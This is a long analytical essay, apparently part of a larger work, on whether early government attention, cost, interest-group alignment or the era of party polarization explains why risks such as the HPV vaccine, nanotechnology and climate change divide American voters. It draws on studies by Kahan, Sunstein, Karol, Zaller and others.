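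The view that early attention can divide the parties could mean either of two things. One is that early entry into politics is itself divisive, so government should wait. The other is that the manner of entry divides people, so a loud campaign, a divisive sponsor or a compulsory remedy would cause trouble at any date and a quiet start would not. Ozone is evidence against the first claim, since the spray-can bans of the 1970s did not set the parties against each other. The second is harder to test, and researchers have mostly tested it on the HPV vaccine.

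### Hepatitis B and HPV

HPV and hepatitis B are both viruses that spread by sexual contact. HPV causes cervical cancer, which kills about 3,000 American women a year, and hepatitis B causes liver cancer. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies why people disagree about risks, compared the vaccines against them in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (2013).

In the 1990s the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all children. State health officials then added it to the vaccines required for school enrolment, using powers that legislatures had given them long before. Connecticut's law, which is typical, tells the state's health commissioner to set the standard, following schedules from the CDC and two associations of doctors. No legislator has to vote on a particular vaccine, so interest groups have little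 to lobby over and reporters little to cover. Insurers and federal programmes for uninsured children pay for the shots in the meantime, and most parents first hear of a new vaccine from their child's doctor. *A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) reports that by the time of the HPV dispute, more than 90 percent of Americans aged 13 and 14 had received the hepatitis B vaccine.

The HPV vaccine started out the same way. In June 2006 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Gardasil, made by the drug company Merck. That month the CDC recommended it for girls aged 11 and 12, because it does not help anyone who has already caught the virus. If entry into politics means the first action by national government, both vaccines entered through expert agencies, without a vote in Congress. The states then treated them differently. Three months after the approval, Michigan legislators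 introduced a bill to require the HPV vaccine for girls entering sixth grade. Another 23 states and the District of Columbia considered similar proposals over the next four years, but only Virginia and the District passed one (Gollust, Dempsey and colleagues, 2010, *Controversy Undermines Support For State Mandates On The Human Papillomavirus Vaccine*).

Kahan and Landrum blame three decisions by Merck. The company asked the FDA for fast-track review, which the agency reserves for serious conditions. HPV was known to pose such a danger only to women, through cervical cancer, so the first approval covered only girls and women. Merck then paid for a national campaign, run through Women in Government, to get state legislatures to require the vaccine. Kahan and Landrum describe the group as well known for supporting sex education and opposing limits on abortion, though it is formally a bipartisan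 association of women state legislators. Finally, Merck donated to the re-election campaign of Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, whom religious conservatives admired.

In February 2007 Perry issued an executive order that made Texas the first state to require the vaccine for school. It briefly seemed that support from a conservative might soften opposition elsewhere. Reporters then uncovered Merck's contribution to Perry and its payments to Women in Government, and Merck ended its lobbying campaign the same month. The legislature overturned the order before any girl had received a shot under it, and Perry dropped a threat to veto the reversal.

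Kahan attributes Merck's hurry to competition. GlaxoSmithKline was seeking approval for a rival vaccine, Cervarix, and quick school requirements would have secured the market for Gardasil. Without fast-track review, Kahan argues, the FDA would have approved both vaccines for both sexes about three years later, and health boards could have added them to the vaccines required for school, as they had done with hepatitis B. Religious groups had promised not to oppose approval of the vaccine as long as no legislature made it compulsory, so their objection was to a mandate. But girls who caught the virus during those three years would have missed the vaccine's protection.

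It is less clear that the parties divided. Women's organizations lobbied for requirements and religious groups such as Focus on the Family lobbied against them, but elected politicians were harder to place. In Texas, a Republican legislature overturned a Republican governor's order. New Mexico's legislature passed a requirement, and Bill Richardson, a Democrat, vetoed it. Virginia had a Republican legislature and a Democratic governor when it adopted its law, after Merck had agreed to make the vaccine there. Most parents did not favour a state requirement, according to Mott Poll's *Majority of U.S. parents not in favor of state HPV vaccine mandates*, so the reluctance probably reached well beyond religious conservatives.

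Kahan also points to vaccination rates. By 2013 only 33 percent of adolescent girls and 7 percent of boys had completed the HPV series. This is weak evidence of a political divide, because most states required the hepatitis B vaccine for school but almost none required the HPV vaccine, and a requirement raises the vaccination rate whatever parents think of the vaccine.

### Testing how people react to arguments about HPV

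Kahan's explanation relies on what he calls cultural cognition, the tendency of people to fit their beliefs about a danger to those that prevail in their own group. Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested this by surveying 1,538 American adults online in April and August 2007, and reported the results in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (2008; journal version 2010). They placed each person on two scales, one from hierarchical (comfortable with traditional roles and authority) to egalitarian, and the other from individualist (believing that people should look after themselves) to communitarian. They expected hierarchical individualists to be the most suspicious of a compulsory vaccine for girls, because it seemed to condone teenage sex and overrode parents' choices, and egalitarian communitarians to be the least.

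The first group, of 254 people, was told only that some public health experts favoured vaccinating all girls and others opposed it. Another 252 people also read an argument on each side, without named authors. The remaining 1,032 read the same two arguments beneath photographs of invented professors, whose book titles indicated their values. One was credited with *The War on American Manhood*, another with *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. Everyone then answered seven questions, which the researchers combined into a score from 1 to 4, with higher scores for people who saw more risk and less benefit. The table shows the researchers' estimates for a typical member of each group.

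| What people read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, no named source | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Professors arguing as their values would suggest | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Professors arguing against what their values would suggest | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Professors equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

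Reading the unsigned arguments made both groups more worried, but the increase was far larger among hierarchical individualists, so the gap between the groups more than tripled. The gap grew further when a professor like the reader argued the side the reader was already inclined to believe and a professor unlike the reader argued the other. It almost vanished when the professors swapped sides.

Kahan and colleagues did not recommend staging such reversals, because they thought the public would suspect manipulation and become more certain of its first view. They cited the uproar over Perry as an example. They suggested instead finding people of varied outlooks who sincerely held each position.

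The experiment supports the claim about manner fairly well, because the same arguments divided people by very different amounts depending on who made them. It is weaker evidence about parties. The named sources were professors, whereas other experiments directly measure how politicians influence their own voters. The table also groups people by worldview rather than party, and when no source was named, worldview alone accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in scores. The first wave of the survey was in April 2007, two months after Perry's order, and the worldview groups were still only 0.16 points apart among people who read no arguments. If the national dispute had already divided the public by worldview, one would expect a larger gap.

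### Controversy in the news

Gollust and colleagues tested the narrower question of whether simply learning that a policy is controversial changes people's opinion of it. In June and July 2009 they gave 598 American adults one of two invented news briefs about a law to require the HPV vaccine. In one, politicians and medical experts supported the law. The other reported conflict over it but gave no reasons for the opposition. Of those who read about agreement, 37.3 percent supported requiring the vaccine before ninth grade, compared with 22.8 percent of those who read about conflict. The two groups had equally favourable views of vaccines in general.

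A few sentences lowered support by 14.5 points. That is a large drop, but it is not evidence of partisan sorting, because Gollust and colleagues did not report results by party. Support may have fallen by the same amount in both parties. They did compare parents with other people, and people who had heard of HPV with people who had not, and found no differences. They also could not tell whether the drop came from the disagreement among politicians or among doctors, since the brief mentioned both.

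Two of the researchers, Fowler and Gollust, returned to that problem in *The Content and Effect of Politicized Health Controversies* (2015), which examined news coverage of the HPV debate and of a 2009 dispute over breast cancer screening guidelines. Neither story began as a political controversy, according to Wesleyan University's *Fowler on the Effects of Politicization of Vaccines in the Media*. Once reporters mentioned politicians or party conflict, though, later stories continued to do so, even as the number of stories fell. In an experiment that Fowler and Gollust summarized in *Why journalists covering vaccinations should drop the politics* (2015), reading about political controversy slightly lowered support among people who were less likely to have seen such news before, but reading about controversy in general did not.

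That result fits the early-divides view, because political news had its effect on the people who had heard least. But the effect was small, and a larger experiment had a different result. In *Effects of politicized media coverage*, Fowler, Nagler and colleagues (2022) gave 3,012 adults news articles about either the HPV vaccine or mask-wearing against Covid-19 in the summer of 2020. Some articles just reported new official advice, while others added controversy, scientific uncertainty or party conflict. All of the additions made readers more confused and upset, but none changed their opinions about policy. At the least, a single hostile news story does not reliably turn people against a policy. The two results may both be right, because the HPV article in the larger experiment concerned a recommendation for young adults, not a rule for schoolgirls, and the vaccine was no longer new.

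### Objections to the comparison

The hepatitis B and HPV vaccines differed in more than the route they took. Gollust and colleagues note that the FDA had approved the HPV vaccine only for girls, that the proposed rules applied to middle schools when most school vaccine rules apply to kindergarten, and that journalists focused on the sexual transmission of the virus. The HPV vaccine was also expensive, at about $360 for three doses. Hepatitis B spreads through blood and from mother to baby as well as through sex, so a doctor could recommend that vaccine without discussing a child's future sex life. It was also more familiar. The first hepatitis B vaccine had been on the American market since 1981, about ten years before the CDC recommended it for all infants, while legislators proposed to require Gardasil within months of its arrival on the market.

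The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, accepts some of this. It calls the usual explanation, that the HPV vaccine touched on gender roles, premarital sex and parental authority, "not wrong" but "incomplete", because hepatitis B is also sexually transmitted and causes cancer. Kahan concedes that a vaccine for boys and girls was "a much less jarring proposal". But he attributes the restriction to girls to Merck's choice of fast-track review, and the FDA approved Gardasil for males in 2009. The age difference was also smaller than it looks, because many of the teenagers in the 90 percent figure were old enough to have received the hepatitis B vaccine after infancy.

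This is a better reply to the objection about sex than any Kahan has on cost or familiarity. The difference in familiarity also partly revives the claim that early entry is harmful. A health board that took up the HPV vaccine in 2009 would have had three years of experience with it as well as a less political procedure, and a comparison of two vaccines cannot separate the effects of these advantages. The controversy over sex also began before the legislatures got involved. *Time* ran an article about a war over the "promiscuity vaccine" in June 2006, three months before the Michigan bill.

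Another objection is that Kahan explained both stories after he knew how they had ended, when almost any difference between a failure and a success can look like the cause. Kahan and Landrum reply that their account "is not a product of 20/20 hindsight". Public health experts warned at the time that the campaign would drag the vaccine into politics, and Kahan's own team ran its experiments in 2007, when, they say, there was still time to change course. No one at the FDA or the CDC had the job of acting on the warnings, though nobody had dismissed them.

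The dates support only part of this reply. James Colgrove, a historian of public health, discussed the ethics and politics of compulsory HPV vaccination in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2006, before Perry's order. But the first wave of the experiment was in April 2007, and the critical editorial that Kahan and Landrum cite from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* appeared that May, both after Merck had given up its campaign.

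Kahan and Landrum also point to Rhode Island, where health officials added the HPV vaccine to the seventh-grade requirements in 2015 without a legislative vote. Some parents protested, but the requirement took effect. One small state is limited evidence, but it shows that a state could still require the vaccine through its health agency after years of controversy. This approach depends on politicians leaving the agencies alone, and after 2020 even the hepatitis B schedule came into dispute.

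### A forecast about nanotechnology

A fairer test would choose a technology before anyone knows whether it will divide people. Kahan's team did this with nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Earlier polls had found that the few Americans who knew about it tended to like it, and some researchers inferred that others would too once they learned more. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) reports a December 2006 survey of 1,862 adults, published in *Nature Nanotechnology* as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). More than 80 percent of them had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology.

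About 1,500 participants read a two-sentence definition and then judged whether the benefits outweighed the risks. About 350 others also read a paragraph on likely benefits, such as stronger materials and new treatments for disease, and a paragraph on possible dangers, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Scores ran from 1 to 4, with higher scores meaning a more favourable view.

| Group | Definition only | Definition and balanced information |
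|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 |

The average barely changed, but the groups moved apart. Hierarchical individualists, who tend to play down dangers from industry, became more favourable, and egalitarian communitarians became less so. People who already knew about nanotechnology had probably learned about it because they liked technology, since they were also less worried than others about guns, mad cow disease and the internet, and knowing about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that.

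The last two rows matter most for a theory of partisan sorting. The parties began level and ended 0.12 points apart on a four-point scale, a gap not marked as statistically significant. Liberals and conservatives did separate significantly, by a lenient one-tailed test. Balanced information can therefore push people with different values apart on a subject that is new to them, but in this experiment it did not clearly divide them by party.

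John Gastil, one of the researchers, said in a release from the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies that as nanotechnology became better known, attitudes "may divide along the same lines that nuclear power or climate change have". But the share of Americans who said they had heard a lot about it fell from 10 percent in 2006 to 5 percent in a Harris poll released in 2012, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Public Awareness of Nanotechnology Continues to Dwindle*. Two years later, 74 percent of 851 adults surveyed called themselves uninformed and 59 percent said the subject was not important to them, as Rose (2015) reports in *Public Perceptions of Nanotechnology*. In the same survey, 36 percent expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, 35 percent expected the reverse, and 57 percent wanted regulation of commercial research. Rose did not break these answers down by party, so a partisan gap is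 possible, but there was no public dispute to produce one.

Europeans have heard more. *Regulatory assessment of nano-enabled health products in public health interest* cites a 2020 survey for the European Chemicals Agency in which 65 percent of respondents knew that some products contained nanomaterials, up from 43 percent in 2005, though few understood how companies used them. Most of those who knew that a product contained a nanomaterial thought it less safe than one without. The survey offers no evidence that this wariness differs by party.

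Nanotechnology is another reason to test the two claims separately. The American government took it up early, and in 2003 Congress passed a law to fund and coordinate research on it. Nobody proposed a compulsory remedy, no company campaigned in the state legislatures, and the funding caused no party dispute that voters noticed. This is further evidence against the claim that early entry into politics divides people in itself. It is weaker evidence on whether the manner of entry matters, because nobody has yet tried to introduce nanotechnology to the public in a divisive way.

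## The view that timing matters less than cost, interests and the party system

On the view that timing is secondary, a risk divides the parties when the remedy is expensive, when the people who would pay for it and the people who want it support different parties, or when the parties already oppose each other on most other subjects. Any of these conditions can hold whether government acts early or late, so each leads to predictions that a timing account does not make. Nanotechnology reached government early and without a party fight, but it also threatened few people's livelihoods, which on this view largely explains the lack of conflict, regardless of timing.

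### The cost of two treaties

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2007) compared the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, in which rich countries promised to limit their greenhouse gases. Kyoto would have required the United States to emit 7 percent less than in 1990 by about 2010, and it set no limits for China or India. The Clinton administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate. According to Sunstein, American officials welcomed the ozone treaty and refused Kyoto largely because of each treaty's domestic costs and benefits. The table gives estimates from the time, in billions of dollars.

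| Effect on the United States | Montreal, all countries take part | Montreal limits, US acts alone | Kyoto, all parties comply | Kyoto limits, US acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| Benefit per dollar of cost | $170 | $65 | 4 cents | nothing |

The Montreal figures are the EPA's, in 1985 dollars. The agency expected more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165 without controls and about 200,000 if countries halved their use of CFCs. The Kyoto figures, in 1990 dollars, come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. They expected the treaty to lower temperatures by only 0.03°C by 2100, since it required small cuts and left out the countries whose emissions were growing fastest. By these estimates, the United States would have gained from following the Montreal limits even if no other country had joined,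 but it would have lost from Kyoto even if every party had complied.

Estimates of this kind are uncertain. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates of Kyoto's cost ranged from $91 billion, if companies could buy emission permits anywhere in the world, to $852 billion, if they could not trade at all. Even the lower figure is more than seven times the benefit. An early Clinton administration study put the cost to an average family at $70 to $110 a year in higher energy bills, while an industry-funded study put it at $2,700 per household. Sunstein considers the industry figure wildly inflated, but the argument depends only on officials having believed the treaty was a bad bargain.

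Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein had underestimated how many more activities contribute to climate change than to ozone depletion, and how much more governments would have to do to address climate change. If anything, that criticism strengthens the cost explanation. Spray cans were easier to give up than electricity and petrol. Sunstein notes that Americans cut their demand for aerosols by more than half after the first warnings, before the government banned anything.

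But the comparison explains why a government accepts or rejects a treaty, not why parties divide. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously. In 1997 it also voted 95 to 0 to urge President Clinton not to accept climate limits that would harm the economy or exempt developing countries. In that case, an expensive remedy united the parties in opposition. Cost can sort the parties only if it falls more heavily on one party's supporters or donors than on the other's, and national totals don't show whether it does.

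### How industries and environmental groups joined opposite parties

In *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (2018), the political scientist David Karol uses the scores from 0 to 100 that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group, gives members of Congress for their votes. In 1969–70 Democrats already scored higher on average, but the difference was modest and most members had mixed records. By 2015–16 most members were near one end of the scale, with Democrats at the top and Republicans at the bottom.

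Part of the change was geographical. White Southerners moved to the Republicans, mostly for reasons unrelated to the environment, and the oil states of Texas, Louisiana and Oklahoma moved with them. In 1971–72 energy and mining accounted for 0.40 percent of employment in the constituencies of Democratic members and 0.27 percent in those of Republicans. By 2015–16 the figures were 0.24 percent for Democrats and 0.74 percent for Republicans. Farm employment also shifted toward Republican constituencies. A limit on fossil fuels would once have hurt both parties' constituencies about equally, but it would now hurt mostly Republican ones.

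Geography cannot be the whole explanation, though. Some states elect one senator from each party, who answer to the same voters. Karol found that the gap in environmental scores within these pairs was about as wide as the gap across the whole Senate, and in a few Congresses wider.

Karol answers that organized groups joined the parties. In 1976 the League called Jimmy Carter "outstanding" and Gerald Ford "hopeless" but endorsed neither. Four years later, alarmed by Ronald Reagan, it endorsed Carter, and it has backed every Democratic presidential nominee since. The Sierra Club, an older and larger environmental group, followed in 1984. Industry sided with the Republicans. In 1990, Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress and received 51 percent of commercial banks' donations, but oil and gas producers gave 62 percent of theirs to Republicans. That share has since risen considerably.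 In 2016, Republicans received 3 percent of environmental donors' money.

Karol (2019) argues in *Red, Green, and Blue* that interest groups change parties and are changed by them. Politicians' positions attract groups to a party, and the groups then give its politicians a reason to keep those positions. If Karol is right, the parties should sort on a risk when the affected industries and campaigners choose sides, whatever the date of the first hearing or law. A risk whose industry has allies in both parties should stay unsorted even if government takes it up late.

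### From politicians to voters

*Issue Evolution* (1989), Edward Carmines and James Stimson's study of race in American politics, describes how a division of this kind reaches the public. In the 1950s the parties in Congress did not differ clearly on civil rights. The 1958 elections brought a group of liberal northern Democrats into the Senate, and in 1964 the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater for president shortly after he voted against the Civil Rights Act. Next, activists with strong views on race joined the party whose leaders now agreed with them. Ordinary voters then noticed the difference between the parties, and over the following years their views on race came to match their party's more closely.

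Carmines and Stimson thought that few issues get this far. They compared issues to species, most of which die out because conditions do not suit them. They also distinguished hard issues, which take knowledge to judge, from easy ones, to which people can respond by instinct. Most technical risks begin as hard issues, such as the chain reaction of chlorine in the upper atmosphere. Most of the opposition to the HPV vaccine was to the proposal to make it compulsory for schoolgirls, which was an easy issue.

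On this account, the important date is when party leaders visibly disagree, which may be long after the government has acted. Congress passed a civil rights law in 1957 with votes from both parties, seven years before Goldwater's nomination. The environment fits this account less well than race does. Since 1973 the General Social Survey, an academic poll, has asked Americans whether the government spends too little or too much on protecting the environment. According to Karol, Democrats supported spending more than Republicans did from the first year, and the gap between the parties' voters has grown in broadly the same way as the gap in Congress, without an obvious delay. Voters may have needed less guidance from politicians on pollution than the theory implies.

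### Parties that were already far apart

The remaining explanation is the era in which a risk arrives. The table gives the distance between the parties' average roll-call scores, calculated from the Brookings tables, for the 1970s, the late 1980s and the last Congress those tables cover. It also gives the share of House members who sided with their party on votes where most Democrats opposed most Republicans.

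| Congress | Distance, House | Distance, Senate | House Democrats voting with their party | House Republicans voting with theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–76 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 75% (1975) | 78% (1975) |
| 1987–88 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 88% (1987) | 79% (1987) |
| 2015–16 | 1.08 | 0.94 | 95% (2015) | 94% (2015) |

More recent figures come from a later release of the scores with a somewhat different scale, so they do not belong in the same table. In that release, the average House Republican moved from 0.25 in 1971–72 to nearly 0.51 in 2021–22, and the average House Democrat from −0.31 to −0.38, according to Pew Research Center's *The polarization in today's Congress has roots that go back decades*. The distance between the parties therefore grew from about 0.56 to 0.89, and Republicans accounted for most of the growth. Capital News Service reported in *Congress disagreeing on funding isn't new*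 (2025) that the distance in the Senate was more than 0.9 in October 2025, and judged the current Congress on course to be the most divided since the Second World War. Saunders notes in *Watch Congress Evolve in Two and a Half Minutes* that the share of roll calls that split the parties in 2025 was the highest since Congressional Quarterly began counting in 1953.

These averages help show how easily a sponsor can build a majority. In 1971–72 the House parties overlapped: 144 Republicans had scores to the left of the rightmost Democrat, and 52 Democrats had scores to the right of the leftmost Republican. A sponsor worried about a new chemical could find partners in the other party who voted much as the sponsor did. Pew Research Center found no such overlap in the House after 2002 or in the Senate after 2004. The scoring method also used to need a second scale for subjects that cut across the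 usual left–right division, as civil rights once did. Since about 2000 the second scale has explained little, because members divide along left–right lines on almost everything. A technical risk that arrived in 1975 might have produced its own coalition, but one that arrived in 2020 would probably have split members along existing lines.

Roll-call scores make members on the far left or right look moderate when they vote against a party bill for not going far enough. UChicago News' *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds* reports that the political scientists Fowler and Lewis corrected for these protest votes and found that Congress is more polarized than the usual scores suggest, and that the rise in polarization began well before the 1940s. This weakens the case for a sudden break in the 1970s.

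### What would count against it

A theory with three causes can explain almost any outcome afterwards. If a risk does not divide the parties, proponents can say that the remedy was cheap. If it was expensive, they can say that the affected interests had allies in both parties, and if those interests took sides, that the parties in Congress were close together. The view is useful only if its predictions are made beforehand, so a researcher testing it should estimate the cost of the remedy, check where the affected industries and campaigners send their money, and record the distance between the parties before looking at how voters divided.

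Each explanation can fail when taken separately, and the cases already include some evidence against each. If cost decides the outcome, a remedy with a cheap substitute should pass easily at any date. Yet 27 Republican senators voted against the Kigali Amendment on HFCs in 2022, although the companies that made and used the gases supported it.

The coalition explanation would fail if parties sorted on a risk before any organized group had taken a side. It also has to allow for groups evidently settling in opposite parties without a fierce dispute following. Labour unions stayed with the Democrats after the Second World War, yet the conflict over labour law died down for many years. Karol points out that Eisenhower and Nixon, both Republicans, even appointed union leaders as secretary of labor.

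The era explanation is weakest on its own. The distance between the parties in the House was 0.61 when climate change reached the public and 0.87 when GM crops did, yet climate was the issue that divided them. The distance grew by only about 0.1 between the arrival of ozone and that of climate, but the two issues had very different political histories. The explanation does better if the parties' present distance matters more than their distance when the risk arrived. It then predicts that agreement on an older risk will weaken as the parties separate, which fits the Senate's unanimous vote on the ozone treaty in 1988 and its divided vote in 2022. It also implies that a risk's early arrival does not permanently protect it from partisan division.

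The strongest evidence against this view would be two risks with similar costs, coalitions and Congresses, where the one that government took up decades sooner after its first warning then divided voters much less. The five cases include no such pair, but other countries might provide one. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change* compares the United States and Australia, which had not ratified Kyoto, with Canada, Japan, Russia and the European Union, which had, and considers electoral incentives, policymakers' values and political institutions. Cost alone does not easily explain why Canada ratified. Sunstein reports that its emissions rose 24 percent between 1990 and 2003, compared with 13 percent in the United States, and its target was almost as strict. He suggests that some governments may have treated the limits as goals, since the treaty had no real penalties.

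### The reply: early action changes the costs

People who think timing matters can accept most of this and still reject the conclusion, because government action changes costs and coalitions, and they can cite Sunstein in support. The American restrictions of the 1970s gave companies a strong incentive to find substitutes and left them with less to lose from a treaty. When the United States proposed a worldwide ban on CFCs in spray cans in 1983, it had already made that change and faced little further expense. Britain had not, and its government led the resistance because the ban would have hurt its largest producer, Imperial Chemical Industries. On this reading, the $21 billion in the table was low partly because the United States had started early. The restrictions may be only part of the explanation, though, since American shoppers had turned away from aerosols before them and CFC exports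 mattered a great deal to Britain.

Early action may also come before the interests organize. Karol finds that in 1971–72 a member's age, education and region helped predict votes on the environment, along with party. By 2015–16 party had displaced most of the other influences. When a subject is new, members are freer to vote their own views because the groups allied with their party have not yet made clear what they want. A bill on a risk can therefore attract support in its first years that it could not attract twenty years later.

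The history of environmental policy shows the limits of this reply. Richard Nixon, a Republican, proposed the EPA and signed the National Environmental Policy Act and the Endangered Species Act, which had passed Congress with huge majorities. Government acted before most of the groups chose sides, and the laws lasted, but the parties still divided over the environment. The laws may have helped to organize the opposition. Karol's cycle begins when politicians make policy that gives groups a reason to join a party, and Reagan campaigned as an ally of the Sagebrush Rebellion, a western movement against federal control of land. Early entry can therefore explain the survival of a policy better than it can explain a lack of sorting among voters.

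The reply is also weaker where the industry is much older than the warning. People had been mining coal for centuries before the climate warning of 1965, and mine owners, miners and power companies already had their own organizations, so no government could have acted on the warning before those interests organized. Governments could have started work on substitutes sooner, though, which might have made the remedy cheaper by the time the parties came to argue about it.

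## Do voters follow party leaders on technical risks?

All three views of timing assume that voters take their position on an unfamiliar risk at least partly from their party's leaders. Political scientists use the term "party cue" for a signal from leaders about which position their supporters should take. If voters ignored these cues, a deal or a quarrel in Congress would have little effect on public opinion, whenever it happened.

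### How a message becomes an opinion

The political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account of this mechanism in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He called its three steps receive, accept and sample.

People must first receive a message, meaning they come across it and understand it. This is more likely the more attention they pay to the issue. They then accept or resist the message. People tend to resist arguments that clash with their existing outlook, but according to the teaching handout *John Zaller's RAS Model*, they do so only if they have "the contextual information necessary" to notice the clash. A cue often supplies that information. For example, a conservative may accept an unattributed argument for restricting a chemical but reject it on learning that a liberal senator made it.

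The last step comes when a pollster asks a question. Zaller thought that people seldom have a fixed attitude on a specific issue. Instead, they hold a mix of considerations, or reasons for and against, and answer by averaging those that come to mind most easily, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. Recent thoughts come to mind more easily than old ones. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) uses this idea to explain why the same people often give different answers to the same question a few months apart, and why small changes in a questionnaire can shift the results.

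An example with invented probabilities shows what follows from these steps. Suppose that a quarter of each party's supporters are attentive, and that nobody has yet heard of a certain chemical. An attentive person has an 80 percent chance of receiving any given message about it, and an inattentive person has a 20 percent chance. Both accept 90 percent of the messages they receive from their own party's leaders. Attentive people accept only 10 percent of those they receive from the other party, while inattentive people accept 50 percent because they often fail to notice who sent them. Someone who has accepted arguments on only one side gives that side's answer. Someone who has accepted none, or one on each side, tosses a coin.

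If the leaders of both parties call for restrictions, 80 percent of attentive people receive the message and 90 percent of those accept it, or 72 in every 100. The other 28 choose at random, and 14 of them support restrictions, so support among attentive people is 86 percent in both parties. If Party A's leaders call for restrictions and Party B's leaders oppose them, 72 of every 100 attentive Party A supporters still accept their own leaders' argument, but 8 accept Party B's. The other 20 choose at random, which brings support for restrictions to 82 percent. By the same arithmetic, support among attentive Party B supporters is 18 percent.

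| Share supporting restrictions | Leaders agree: both parties | Leaders split: Party A | Leaders split: Party B | Party gap when leaders split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 86% | 82% | 18% | 64 points |
| Inattentive | 59% | 54% | 46% | 8 points |
| All supporters | 66% | 61% | 39% | 22 points |

When party leaders disagree, attentive voters divide the most because they hear more of what their own leaders say, and they recognize and reject more of what the other side says. Inattentive voters hear little, and some of what they accept comes from the other party and cancels out their own leaders' argument. When both parties' leaders support a policy, attentive voters are also the most likely to support it.

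Earlier models described how people receive and accept a single flow of messages. *Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller, 1991) added a second, opposing flow to describe what happens when leaders disagree. The paper's main historical example was the Vietnam War. In 1964, when most leaders of both parties backed the war, support was highest among attentive Americans, both liberal and conservative. By 1970 leaders had divided, and attentive liberals had turned against the war while attentive conservatives still largely supported it.

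That pattern fits the model, but it does not prove that anyone followed a leader. Attentive people also know more about the policies and may hold firmer principles, so they might have divided without following leaders. Experiments can separate these explanations because the researcher can keep the policy the same and change only who supports it.

### Experiments that change the sponsor

*How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, 2013) reports two American experiments, one on offshore oil drilling and one on immigration. Participants read competing arguments, some strong and others weak. Some participants read only the arguments. Others also learned which side each party tended to take, and read either that the parties were not far apart and had members on both sides, or that they were far apart and mostly united.

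People tended to side with the stronger argument, even against their party's usual position, unless the parties were far apart. In that case, they sided with their party even when it had the weaker argument, and they were more confident in the opinions they formed this way. *Political parties shape public opinion, but their influence is limited* (Mullinix, 2017) similarly found in a nationally representative survey that a party's endorsement matters more when the parties are highly polarized.

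This supplies the missing step in the explanation that sorting depends on the era in which a risk arrives, because it suggests how a wide distance between the parties in Congress could affect what voters think about a new chemical. If Druckman and colleagues are right, that distance changes how voters reason, and a good argument that might have persuaded supporters of both parties in 1975 would persuade fewer of them now. However, the experiment only described the division to participants for a few minutes, and they all already lived in a country with divided parties.

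In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook (2014) asked people about the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007, an American law that tightened fuel economy standards for cars, among other things. They varied which party they said had supported it. People viewed the law more favourably when told their own party had endorsed it and less favourably when told the other party had.

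Pressing people to form an accurate opinion weakened this tendency, and so did describing the law as supported by some politicians in each party. Describing it as supported by both parties in full did not, probably because people could still treat it as their own party's choice. This is mixed evidence for the early-protects view. Support from both parties' leaders can win over both parties' voters, but those voters may be following their leaders as much as ever, and could follow them in opposite directions later.

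Covid-19 allowed a comparison across countries because governments faced the same new danger at about the same time. In *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (2022), Flores, Cole and colleagues ran one experiment with 12,955 people across Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant read about pandemic policies, one emphasising public health and another economic recovery. The researchers attributed the policies to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or nonpartisan experts. Participants rated their support on a seven-point scale centred on zero. The table leaves out those who identified with neither side.

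| Who proposed the policy | Average support |
|---|---|
| Politicians on the respondent's own side | 1.00 |
| Nonpartisan experts | 0.99 |
| Politicians from both sides together | 0.93 |
| Politicians on the other side | 0.66 |

Liberals gave policies an average rating of 1.05 when liberal politicians proposed them and 0.66 when conservatives proposed the same policies. Conservatives gave an average of 0.93 to policies from conservative politicians and 0.66 to those from liberals. Centrists' ratings did not depend on who made the proposal. Liberals supported the policies more than conservatives did overall, but only by 0.14 points, so support depended more on whether the politician shared a person's ideology than on whether that person was liberal or conservative.

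A proposal from both sides won about as much support as one from only a person's own side. Politicians who shared credit with their opponents therefore lost almost nothing among their own supporters, which is some evidence for the early-protects view. Proposals from experts did equally well, and people trusted and liked the experts more than they did their own politicians.

The effects were small, however. The match between a person's politics and the sponsor's accounted for only about half a percent of the variation in answers. The researchers' combined measure of how far each side favoured its own politicians' proposals averaged 0.63 points across the seven countries, but it was 1.13 in Sweden, 1.05 in Italy and 0.04 in Britain. The American figure was not significantly above the average, so an unusual readiness to follow politicians probably doesn't explain why Americans are so divided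 over climate. The measure was 0.88 for the economic policy and 0.38 for the public health policy. People in general liked the public health policy much better, and voters may be harder to divide over a policy they already want.

Flores and colleagues chose Covid-19 partly because opinion about a new virus could not have been polarized beforehand. Their study is therefore closer than most to the early stage of a technical risk, though governments had already imposed restrictions and politicians had argued about them.

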